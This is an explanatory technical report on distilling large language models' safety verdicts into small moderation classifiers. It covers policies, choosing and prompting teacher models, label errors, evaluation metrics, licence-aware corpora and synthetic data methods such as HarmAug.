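# Distilling a large model's safety judgements into a small moderation classifier

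## What a distilled moderation classifier is

A moderation classifier is a program that reads a text and estimates whether it breaks a written set of rules. Companies that run chat assistants run one alongside the assistant to screen what users type, what the assistant writes, or both, and they block or review whatever it flags. A large language model can do this job if given the rules, but having one read every message on a busy service is slow and expensive. To avoid that expense, developers use distillation. They have the large model (the teacher) judge a big collection of texts, train a much smaller model (the student) to reproduce those judgements, and use the student for the daily screening.

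Whether a text is harmful depends on the rules, called the policy. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) writes this as a function, f_p(x), which equals 1 if the text x is harmful under the policy p and 0 if it is not. A policy is usually a list of categories, with a description of what each includes and excludes. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the policy they wrote for OpenAI's moderation classifier. Its hate category includes derogatory stereotypes but excludes hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. They also class "I will kill you" as violence, though they concede that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

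### Judging a prompt and judging a response

Judging a prompt means deciding whether the user's message breaks the policy, for instance by seeking instructions for a weapon. Judging a response means deciding whether the assistant's answer breaks it, given the prompt. The two verdicts can differ: if a user asks how to build a bomb and the assistant declines, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the reverse, in which a user harmlessly asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

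A classifier often needs to see the prompt to judge a response. Under the policy that Inan and colleagues wrote, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply that does not point to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. A classifier that read only a supportive reply would miss the violation. One student can learn to judge both prompts and responses. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) included prompts paired with an empty response in the training data, so their student could also score a prompt before any answer existed.

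### One response, from policy to score

In the tiger example, the teacher is Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, which is used only to judge prompts or responses against a policy. The policy here has three categories: violence and hate (O1), sexual content (O2), and criminal planning (O3). The teacher's input contains this policy, an instruction to judge the assistant's messages rather than the user's, the conversation, and a required output format. The correct output for the tiger answer is "unsafe", with "O3" on the next line. If the instruction is to judge the user's message instead, the correct output is "safe".

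A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The required format makes the verdict the first token, so the probability of "unsafe" at that point serves as a score. Suppose it is 0.96 (this figure and the student's score below are invented). The developer can record the verdict as a hard label, which keeps only the word and is usually stored as a 1, or as a soft label, which keeps the 0.96.

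The developer repeats this for tens of thousands of texts and adjusts the student until its outputs come close to the labels. The trained student can then score the tiger exchange, giving it, say, 0.88. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the operator's software blocks the answer.

The student does not need to be given the policy. The one that Lee and colleagues trained takes only the prompt and the response as input, so anything it learned about the policy came from labelled examples. The teacher, Llama Guard, also takes a list of policy categories. If criminal planning were removed from that list, Llama Guard should pass the tiger answer, because Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some of its training inputs and changed the label to safe. The student would keep flagging the answer until someone retrained it.

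Students come in two main designs. An encoder, such as BERT, reads the whole text in one pass and outputs scores. A decoder, such as Llama Guard, generates text one token at a time, as chat models do. A decoder can also classify text without generating any. Markov and colleagues took a small GPT decoder and replaced its final layer, which chooses the next token, with eight small output networks, one for each category they wanted to detect.

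### Strict and loose distillation

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that a single small model can learn what a large ensemble of models has learned. Hinton and his coauthors argued that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student model trained to match those probabilities learns that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

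"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In a further test, the smaller network's training examples contained no 3s. After one correction to offset its learned tendency not to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

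This is distillation in the strict sense, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities. In the loose sense, it means any training on a larger model's labels. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) already used the word for any transfer from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one.

Work on moderation tends to use the loose sense of distillation. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts, then trained their students on its categories but not its probabilities. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three large models from different developers categorise each text and kept only the texts on which at least two agreed. Lee and colleagues state the strict objective, but they found that training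 on the teacher's labels produced a better student than training on its softened probabilities, and used the labels throughout.

One practical reason for this is that strict distillation needs a teacher that exposes its probabilities, and some do not. Lee and colleagues, for example, could not get them from the software library of WildGuard, another open guard model. Leaving out the probabilities also loses less information than it would with digits or cars, because when the only classes are safe and unsafe, a soft label is a single number. It can show that the tiger answer is closer to the borderline than a bomb recipe, but it holds no ranking of wrong answers for the student to copy. Both senses count as distillation in the rest of this report.

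### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a student screens 1,000 responses from a gold set, which is a set of test examples labelled independently of the teacher. If the teacher had labelled them, every score would measure agreement with the teacher, including its mistakes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Student flags | Student passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
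| Harmless | 20 | 930 | 950 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful (40 of 60, or 0.67). Recall is the share of harmful responses that the student flags (40 of 50, or 0.80). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags (20 of 950, or about 2.1%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.73 here, and it falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

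This list leaves out plain accuracy because harmful text is rare, so a classifier can score well without catching any of it. The student is right about 970 of the 1,000 responses, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 950. Markov and colleagues dropped accuracy for the same reason when they audited their annotators' labels.

Rarity also distorts precision. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts. If the invented student kept its recall and false-positive rate on 100,000 such prompts, it would catch 32 of the 40 harmful ones and raise about 2,100 false alarms, for a precision of 1.5%. A benchmark made up mostly of harmful prompts can inflate precision instead. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used one with 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, on which a program that flagged everything would reach a precision of 91%. Recall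 and the false-positive rate do not depend on the proportion of harmful prompts in the same way, so they are safer to carry over from a test to live traffic, provided the texts are similar.

When a policy has several categories, macro-F1 is the plain average of their F1 scores. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful responses concern crime and 10 concern self-harm. On crime, the student catches 36 and raises 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. On self-harm, it catches 4 and raises 8 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.36. The macro-F1 is 0.59, well below the pooled F1 of 0.73, because the rare category counts as much as the common one.

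All these figures were computed at one threshold. At a higher threshold, the student might flag only 30 responses, 25 of them harmful, which would raise precision to 0.83 and lower recall to 0.50. At a lower threshold, it might flag 90, 45 of them harmful, for a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.90. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and AUPRC is the area under it. AUPRC equals 1 when every harmful text scores above every harmless one. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.05 here, the harmful share of the test set. Because AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks texts, a student can do well on it while running at a badly chosen threshold. Computing AUPRC requires a score for each text, so Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4, which gave them verdicts without probabilities.

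### From human labels to Llama Guard

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier still learned mainly from human annotators' judgements, although GPT-3 wrote example texts for categories where real examples were too rare to collect. OpenAI made the classifier available to developers for free that August, as announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022).

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for labelling content with a large model. Policy experts write the rules and label a small set of examples, then GPT-4 reads the rules and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the two disagree, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the ambiguous parts of the policy, and run the comparison again. Anyone with a lot of text to screen can then use GPT-4's predictions to fine-tune "a much smaller model", which is, in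 outline, a distilled moderation classifier. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that the method did better than lightly trained human moderators but worse than experienced ones.

Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Inan and colleagues objected that existing moderation services did not distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the assistant, enforced fixed policies, and could not be retrained by outsiders. They built a 7-billion-parameter decoder that takes the policy as part of its input. As far as they knew, their work was the first to treat prompts and responses as separate moderation tasks. Llama Guard was not a distilled model in either sense, because Meta's in-house red team, who normally probe models for weaknesses, labelled its 13,997 training and test examples. Meta published the weights, so anyone could run the model and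 read its probabilities. Lee and colleagues and da Cruz Filho and colleagues both use its successor, Llama Guard 3, as the teacher in their experiments.

### Guard models in 2026

Among current moderation models whose sizes are public, the largest is several hundred times the size of the smallest.

| Kind | Examples | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General chat model that receives the policy as an instruction | GPT-4 | not disclosed |
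| Hosted moderation service | OpenAI Moderation, Perspective, Azure AI Content Safety | mostly not disclosed |
| Open guard model, a decoder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian | 1 to 9 billion |
| Small student, a decoder | Qwen2.5 trained on a guard's labels | 0.5 billion |
| Small student, an encoder | DeBERTa-large, DistilBERT, MiniLM | 22 to 435 million |

The range of 1 to 9 billion parameters for open guards comes from an August 2026 paper by da Cruz Filho and colleagues. They based it on publications from 2024, so it describes the established families better than the newest models. OpenAI has since added an open guard, gpt-oss-safeguard. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model for "steerable" labelling, so a small model does not always mean a fixed policy. Choi and colleagues built specialised guards for finance, medicine and law. In finance, for example,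 a request to hide high "haircuts" in an asset valuation looks innocent to anyone who does not know that a haircut is a deduction for risk.

The students in the bottom two rows are small enough to run on hardware that can barely run the open guards. DeBERTa-large has about one-twentieth as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and MiniLM has less than one three-hundredth as many.

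## Obtaining verdicts from the teacher, and the errors they carry

A student learns its teacher's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, so label quality matters before training starts. The developer picks a teacher, gives it a policy, collects its verdicts and corrects those known to be wrong. Errors can enter at each step.

### Choosing the teacher

The most direct way to choose a teacher is to run several candidates on a gold set. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did this before labelling their 97,000 prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1 (0.517) and the lowest false-positive rate on harmless prompts (6.8%). A teacher also has to assign every category the student is meant to learn. Llama Guard 3 8B assigned labels for self-harm and sensitive information, two rare categories that the 1-billion-parameter version largely failed to use.

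The team left out guards with more than 8 billion parameters because their graphics card had only 8 GB of memory, so they did not establish whether a larger teacher would have produced a better student. They also chose the teacher on the benchmark that they later used to compare it with its students. This may slightly inflate the teacher's score, since the top scorer among closely matched models has often been a little lucky with the test texts.

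The best candidate also depends on the texts. When Lee and colleagues tested guards on OpenAI's public moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.81 and the 7-billion-parameter Aegis-Guard had 0.70. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot, Aegis-Guard scored higher, with 0.67 to Llama Guard 3's 0.49. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a smaller reversal on the same two datasets. The larger safeguard model scored 82.9% on the moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat, while gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, scored 79.8% and 81.0%. A developer therefore needs a gold set that resembles the traffic the student will screen.

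The developer also needs the right to use the labels. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, together with a usage policy. A developer who labels with a closed model has to check whether the provider's terms allow training another model on its outputs.

### Giving the teacher a policy

Llama Guard 3 outputs codes from its own list of hazards. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept that list and afterwards mapped the codes to their seven categories, so that violent crime and weapons, for example, both became "physical harm". This kind of mapping can merge the teacher's categories but can't add to them. The team's sensitive-information category also covers leaks of confidential company information, which has no code in the public standard behind their categories, so the teacher had no specific label for it.

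With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer writes the policy. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy should contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and four to six short borderline examples. OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but in early tests policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best. Putting several policies into one request lowers accuracy slightly but meaningfully, so a developer with seven categories has to weigh that loss against making seven times as many requests.

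Some researchers give the teacher much less instruction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used a single short paragraph to instruct its judge models to decide whether an answer "adheres to ethical and safety standards" and to count refusals and incoherent text as safe. The paragraph does not define those standards, so each model has to rely on whatever notion of harm it acquired in training. A student trained on such labels would learn that notion, and its developer would have no written definition to consult.

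### Turning the verdict into a probability

The simplest output format is a single character or word. OpenAI's guide suggests 0 for acceptable content and 1 for a violation, or a short structured record that also names the category. With a teacher such as Llama Guard, the developer can also use the probability of the verdict token.

The model computes that probability from raw scores called logits, one (z_t) for each token t in its vocabulary. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Only two tokens matter here, so the developer divides the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe":

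p = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

The sum over the whole vocabulary cancels, so p depends only on the difference between the two logits. In the example of the stolen tiger, suppose "unsafe" has a logit of 4.2 and "safe" has a logit of 1.0. The difference is 3.2, so p is 0.96.

To obtain a hard label, the developer compares p with a threshold, τ. Lee and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which is equivalent to choosing whichever of the two tokens has the higher logit. At a threshold of 0.9, the logit of "unsafe" would have to exceed that of "safe" by about 2.2. A developer whose teacher flags too many texts could raise τ, using a gold set to check how many harmful texts it then misses.

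The probability is less informative when a teacher writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports that harm scores read from the verdict token of GuardReasoner, which reasons first, cluster near 0 and 1. This makes it hard to tell a borderline text from a clear one.

### One guard, a general model or a vote

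A dedicated guard takes little compute to use as a teacher, since its whole answer may be two or three tokens long. A model that reasons from a written policy takes more. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active for any one token, and needs a data-centre graphics card, according to OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI lists offline labelling, where speed matters less than on live traffic, among the model's intended uses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it especially for new or changing harms and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier.

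OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard gave a model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the gold labels on all of them. A model can therefore score low even if it is usually right on each policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the general model it was built from. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%. (OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so ten is only an illustration.) OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who has that many good human labels would probably do better to train on them than to replace them with the model's.

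GPT-4 served as the general model for much of WildGuard's training data. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had other language models write compliant answers and refusals to a large set of prompts. GPT-4 then labelled each item for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and the team recategorised items whose labels did not match what they had intended. They checked GPT-4 against the majority vote of human annotators on 500 items:

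| Question | GPT-4's agreement with the human vote | Agreement among humans (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 92% | 0.55 |
| Is the response harmful? | 82% | 0.50 |
| Did the model refuse? | 95% | 0.72 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Rao and colleagues calculated it on their separate test set, so the two columns describe different items, but both are lowest for response harm. Some of GPT-4's 18% disagreement on that question probably comes from texts on which people disagree too, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

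WildGuard also used OpenAI's moderation service as a teacher, and the team did not audit it. The service supplied the harm labels for 1,888 prompts from real users. These are only 2% of the training items, but the service may label such text poorly, since Lee and colleagues measured its F1 on ToxicChat's real prompts at 0.45.

Human audits are often smaller than WildGuard's. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two annotators checked 128 items from a guard's training set. One agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with a single label. Even with no disagreements in 128 random items, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An audit of this size would include about one item from a category that made up 1% of the data, so the teacher could misjudge most of that category without anyone noticing.

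A developer can also have several teachers vote. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, the majority verdict agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time, averaged over languages, on 200 responses per language. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Horych (2025) in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels scored 5 to 9% higher than their teachers on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that combines true and false positives and negatives. Detecting media bias is a different task from detecting harm, but the result shows that a student trained on several teachers' votes can outperform them.

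The gain from voting depends on whether the teachers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three teachers is wrong on 10% of texts. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three are wrong on the same texts, the majority is still wrong on 10%. For models trained on similar data with similar methods, the majority's error rate is likely to fall between these two figures.

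Where human verdicts already exist, the developer can use them as the labels instead of the teacher's. One set of instructions in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives the teacher the annotators' verdict and asks it only to write the reasoning that supports that verdict. This keeps the teacher's wrong verdicts out of the training data, but someone has to label every text by hand first, an expense that distillation is supposed to avoid.

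### Labelling 97,000 prompts

For their August 2026 recipe, da Cruz Filho and colleagues labelled prompts with Llama Guard 3 8B, compressing its weights to 4 bits each to fit it on their 8 GB card. They gave it one prompt per request, in batches of 12, and cut every prompt off at 512 tokens. The model labelled 3.4 prompts a second and finished in about 7.9 hours.

Compressing Llama Guard 3 and truncating its input affect the labels it produces as the teacher. It received only the first 512 tokens, so a long prompt with a harmful ending would look safe. Compression can also change borderline verdicts, as the team noticed when they compressed one of their student models.

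The team also kept a provisional category for each prompt, derived from the labels in its original dataset. They never trained on these categories but used them to check the teacher, and two parts of the corpus stood out.

One dataset consisted of 1,711 synthetic texts in which its makers had deliberately included personal data, yet the teacher often failed to assign the sensitive-information category. The team added the category to all 1,711. This fixes the omission but also treats any text containing personal data as a violation, so a student might learn to flag a customer's own bank letter.

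The other was a pair of collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, whose prompts all request harmful behaviour. Whenever the teacher marked one of these as safe, the team ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on it. If that also failed to flag the prompt, they used the provisional category, and if that didn't resolve it either, they dropped the prompt. They kept roughly 140 prompts because of the smaller model and 11 because of the provisional category, and dropped the remaining 90.

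The weaker model can correct the stronger one because it flags more text in general, including harmless text, and this does no damage when the prompts are already known to be harmful. The 90 dropped prompts are more troubling. Dropping them kept wrong labels out of the training data, but it meant the student was never trained on what were probably some of the harder examples in the two collections.

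Da Cruz Filho and colleagues applied these overrides only when loading the data for training and left the teacher's original labels on disk. They could therefore train the same student with and without the corrections. They used TextCNN, a small network with about 4 million parameters, and trained it once in each condition:

| Measure | With overrides | Without overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, standard test | 0.422 | 0.443 |
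| Macro-F1, adversarial test | 0.534 | 0.521 |
| F1, self-harm | 0.573 | 0.623 |
| Recall, harmful prompts | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| False-positive rate, harmless prompts | 16.7% | 17.3% |

The team treats all these differences as noise, and their results support this. The 95% confidence interval for TextCNN's macro-F1 on the standard test is about 0.06 wide in their main results, so a gap of 0.021 is weak evidence of a real difference. The largest change is in self-harm, a category that neither override targeted. The overrides altered or removed at most 2% of the corpus, and a general benchmark may contain few texts of the kinds they corrected. The ablation gives no sign that the corrections are harmful, but it can't show whether they help on the texts they were meant for.

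### Random and systematic errors

A teacher's error is random if it is equally likely on any text, and systematic if it depends on what the text is about or how it is written. A student can average out random errors but will copy systematic ones, so the type of error matters more than the overall error rate.

Suppose a certain kind of text is harmful with probability q, and each label has a probability η of being flipped at random. The share of these texts with a harmful label is then

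η + (1 − 2η)q

With 30% of labels flipped, a kind of text that is harmful a fraction q of the time gets a harmful label a fraction 0.3 + 0.4q of the time. That is 66% for text that is harmful 90% of the time, and 34% for text that is harmful 10% of the time. Because both shares stay on the correct side of 50%, the student can still reach the right verdicts given enough examples, although its scores will be closer to 0.5.

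Na tested this kind of error on LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. He trained it on 127,465 conversations with labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. In separate runs he flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the training labels at random, and he ran the same test on T5, a smaller model that generates its verdict as text. The scores are averages of F1 over the three tasks:

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard (395 million parameters) | T5 (220 million parameters) |
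|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost only 2.5 points after Na corrupted roughly 38,000 labels for each task, while T5 lost 4.6. The LeanGuard curve comes from a single random seed, but it declines steadily, and the result fits the arithmetic above. This is good evidence that an encoder can tolerate careless labelling.

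Na's result is weak evidence about a teacher that always misjudges the same kind of text. If the teacher marks every text of one kind as safe, even the harmful ones, the student learns that pattern, and more examples reinforce it. The 1,711 texts with personal data were less than 2% of the CPU recipe's corpus, far below Na's 30%. If the teacher had marked all of them as safe and nobody had noticed, the student would have learned from 1,711 examples to ignore personal data, and average F1 might barely have fallen. A more direct test would flip every label for one kind of text and then measure recall on that kind alone.

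Asking a teacher the same question in different ways can expose some errors. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini pick out the words that made a prompt safe or unsafe. The model received each prompt twice, once with a question that presumed the prompt was safe and once with a question that presumed it was unsafe. For unsafe prompts, the paper used as labels only the words that the model listed as unsafe both times. This removes answers that change with the wording of the question, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes under both wordings.

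There is evidence that language models make consistent errors when they label harmful text. Kath and colleagues report that Zhang (2025) found that Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were trained to follow instructions, labelled too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on human preferences, labelled too much. Zhang attributes the under-labelling to training data in which most examples were not abusive, and the over-labelling to safety training that rewards caution. Both tendencies held across several datasets and prompt wordings. All four models are several generations old, so the findings may not describe current teachers, although developers still train chat models to be cautious.

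A vote among LLaMA-2-Chat and similar models would keep their shared bias. If the teacher exposes its probabilities, raising the threshold τ could correct a general tendency to flag too much. It would not help with a particular subject on which the teacher gives harmful texts low scores.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher "a ceiling" because the student inherits its blind spots and their overrides fix only two of them. They could see those two because they knew the right answer in advance for whole collections of text, but they had no such knowledge for most of the corpus. Horych's students outperformed their teachers, however, which suggests that a teacher's systematic errors limit a student more than random errors do.

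### An inherited habit

The clearest case of inheritance in the CPU recipe concerns texts that break more than one rule. For example, a message that reveals a colleague's home address and calls on people to attack him there contains both sensitive information and physical harm. Llama Guard 3 can list several categories for one text, but it almost never did. Of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the commercially usable part of the corpus, 13 (0.05%) carried two categories, and none did in the rest of the corpus.

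The student built on Qwen2.5, a small language model that writes its verdict as text, copied the teacher's habit exactly and never named two categories in a verdict on any of the 6,361 test prompts. The encoders and other small networks named two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. They can do this because they have a separate output for each category, and more than one output can exceed the threshold at once.

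The training labels contained almost no examples of harms occurring together, so those extra categories don't prove that the networks had learned which harms co-occur. The extra categories could be correct second findings, or the networks could be confusing neighbouring categories. The test set can't be used to tell which, because its gold labels also give each text only one category.

The habit does no harm if the operator only blocks or passes messages, but it matters if different categories trigger different responses, such as showing a crisis line's number when a message is flagged for self-harm. A message that combines self-harm with another violation might then be blocked without the user seeing the number. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to relabel the corpus with an independent verdict for each category. With a teacher such as gpt-oss-safeguard, that could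 mean one request per category, or seven times as many requests.

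## Choosing and generating the training text

A small student usually isn't given the policy, so it has to learn the rules from the texts its teacher has labelled. Llama Guard 3 may recognise a plan to steal something as criminal, but if none of the texts it labels are about theft, the student can only generalise from what it learned about other crimes. Soft labels made up for the 3s missing from the student's training data in Hinton and his coauthors' experiment, but they would not make up for missing texts about theft, because a teacher's probability that an insult is harmful contains no information about theft.

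Most developers start with public datasets. They can fill the gaps with real traffic or with text that a language model writes for the purpose.

### Public datasets and real traffic

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues built their corpus entirely from public datasets. They converted 25 to a common format and used 24, leaving out a set of multiple-choice questions whose answer key was withheld. The sources include WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard, and collections of toxic comments, attempts to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour, and requests for medical advice.

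Reusing public datasets gives broad coverage with little effort, but the mix depends on what earlier researchers chose to collect. About 68% of the texts in the finished corpus are safe, and only about 1,300 involve self-harm. No public collection of leaked company information exists, so the student models had few examples from which to learn that part of the policy.

Real traffic is closer to what the student will screen, but harmful examples are hard to find in it. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.04% for self-harm, at which a teacher would have to judge 2.5 million prompts to find 1,000 examples. That would take eight and a half days at the 3.4 prompts a second that da Cruz Filho and colleagues achieved.

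For a language with few public datasets, a developer can ask speakers for help. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on two Polish moderation classifiers, reports collecting 6,885 texts through a public campaign in which more than 1,500 volunteers helped with the labelling. That dataset is about one-fourteenth the size of the CPU recipe's corpus.

### Leaving out non-commercial text

Some public datasets forbid commercial use, so a company can't train its product on them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted every text by licence. Fifteen datasets, with 75,112 texts, allowed commercial use. Another four, with 22,332 texts, had non-commercial or copyleft terms (copyleft licences require anyone who shares a derived work to use the same licence). They used the remaining datasets only for testing.

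To measure the cost of this restriction, the team trained TextCNN once on the commercial texts and once on both groups, with the same teacher and settings:

| Measure | Commercial text only | With non-commercial text |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, standard test | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial test | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| F1, self-harm | 0.573 | 0.645 |
| Recall, harmful prompts | 48.7% | 50.0% |
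| False-positive rate, harmless prompts | 16.7% | 19.3% |

The extra 22,332 texts changed macro-F1 on the standard test by 0.005, and the team concludes that the restriction does almost no harm. The comparison uses one random seed and one of the smallest students. The same network has a macro-F1 of 0.451 in the team's main results, at least 0.024 away from both figures in the table, so whatever differed between those runs had a larger effect than the extra text. The gain on self-harm is larger, but the self-harm score also changed by 0.049, probably because of noise, when the team switched off the label overrides. A company can reasonably take the result as a sign that it isn't losing much from the restriction, though a student with more capacity might make better use of the additional text.

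### HarmAug

Lee and colleagues wanted to distil Llama Guard 3 into DeBERTa-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. They started with WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples, but argued that its harmful instructions were not varied enough, so a student trained on them would overfit and miss new kinds of harmful request. They developed HarmAug to add variety.

The researchers got Gemma 1.1, a 2-billion-parameter language model, to write 100,000 harmful instructions. They made three versions of each instruction: one with a refusal written by a second model, one with a harmful response written by a third, and one with an empty response, for judging the prompt alone. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge every version, then added the judged examples to WildGuardMix and trained DeBERTa on the combined data.

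The paired responses are useful because they separate the harm in the response from the harm in the instruction. If the teacher marks the refusal as safe and the harmful response as unsafe, a student can't get both right by looking only at the instruction.

The table compares the teacher with two DeBERTa students, one trained on WildGuardMix alone ("plain") and one trained on WildGuardMix plus the generated examples. The students' scores are averages of three training runs. The first two tests contain only prompts, and the other two contain prompts with responses.

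| Test | F1: teacher | F1: plain | F1: HarmAug | AUPRC: teacher | AUPRC: plain | AUPRC: HarmAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

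Average F1 rose from 0.7274 to 0.7357, and average AUPRC from 0.7962 to 0.8362. Nearly all the AUPRC gain came from the two prompt-only tests, while scores on the two response tests barely changed. This is consistent with HarmAug helping mainly by widening the range of prompts. On OpenAI's dataset, AUPRC rose by 0.092 but F1 by only 0.014, which suggests that the student became much better at ranking texts but its threshold was badly placed for that dataset.

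Lee and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of making new examples by swapping, inserting and deleting words or replacing them with synonyms. This lowered average F1 to 0.7133 but raised AUPRC to 0.8161, about half of HarmAug's gain. When they repeated HarmAug with five other models writing the instructions, four gave a higher AUPRC than the word edits, but by less than 0.01. Gemma, the smallest generator, did best by a clear margin. The paper doesn't explain why, and with only three runs per generator, some of Gemma's lead could be luck.

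To check whether the new text was more varied, the team grouped the prompts by similarity. The original dataset formed 65 clusters, and the combined one formed 332. A dataset this much larger could form more clusters without being more varied, so the count is only rough evidence of diversity. AUPRC rose as the team increased the generated set from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, but by less each time. The team suspects that the generator's output was becoming repetitive.

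The plain DeBERTa already had a higher average F1 than its teacher, 0.7274 to 0.7080. The student had also learned from WildGuardMix's own labels, which came largely from GPT-4, and these probably explain much of its lead. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained on the same dataset, differs from Llama Guard 3 in a similar way to the student, with a lower F1 on OpenAI's dataset (0.727) and a higher one on ToxicChat (0.655) and WildGuardMix (0.750). Training DeBERTa on WildGuardMix's labels alone would show how much the teacher added.

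### Generating text from a policy

HarmAug's generator received examples from an existing dataset, which helps little when the policy covers harms that no dataset contains. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) started from the policy instead in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They built Roblox Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard for the games platform Roblox. The guard's 25 categories include asking for donations and directing users to other platforms.

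A language model, given the policy, wrote prompts that might lead a chatbot to break each rule. Three other models wrote the responses, and two larger ones judged them. This produced about 174,000 examples, or 45% of the training set. The rest came from public datasets.

The team then trained the same model without the generated examples. These are its F1 scores on some of the tests:

| Test | With generated text | Without generated text |
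|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own benchmark | 79.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 70.3% | 49.2% |
| WildGuard responses | 80.6% | 68.3% |
| XSTest | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| ToxicChat | 79.1% | 74.8% |
| BeaverTails | 87.3% | 85.3% |
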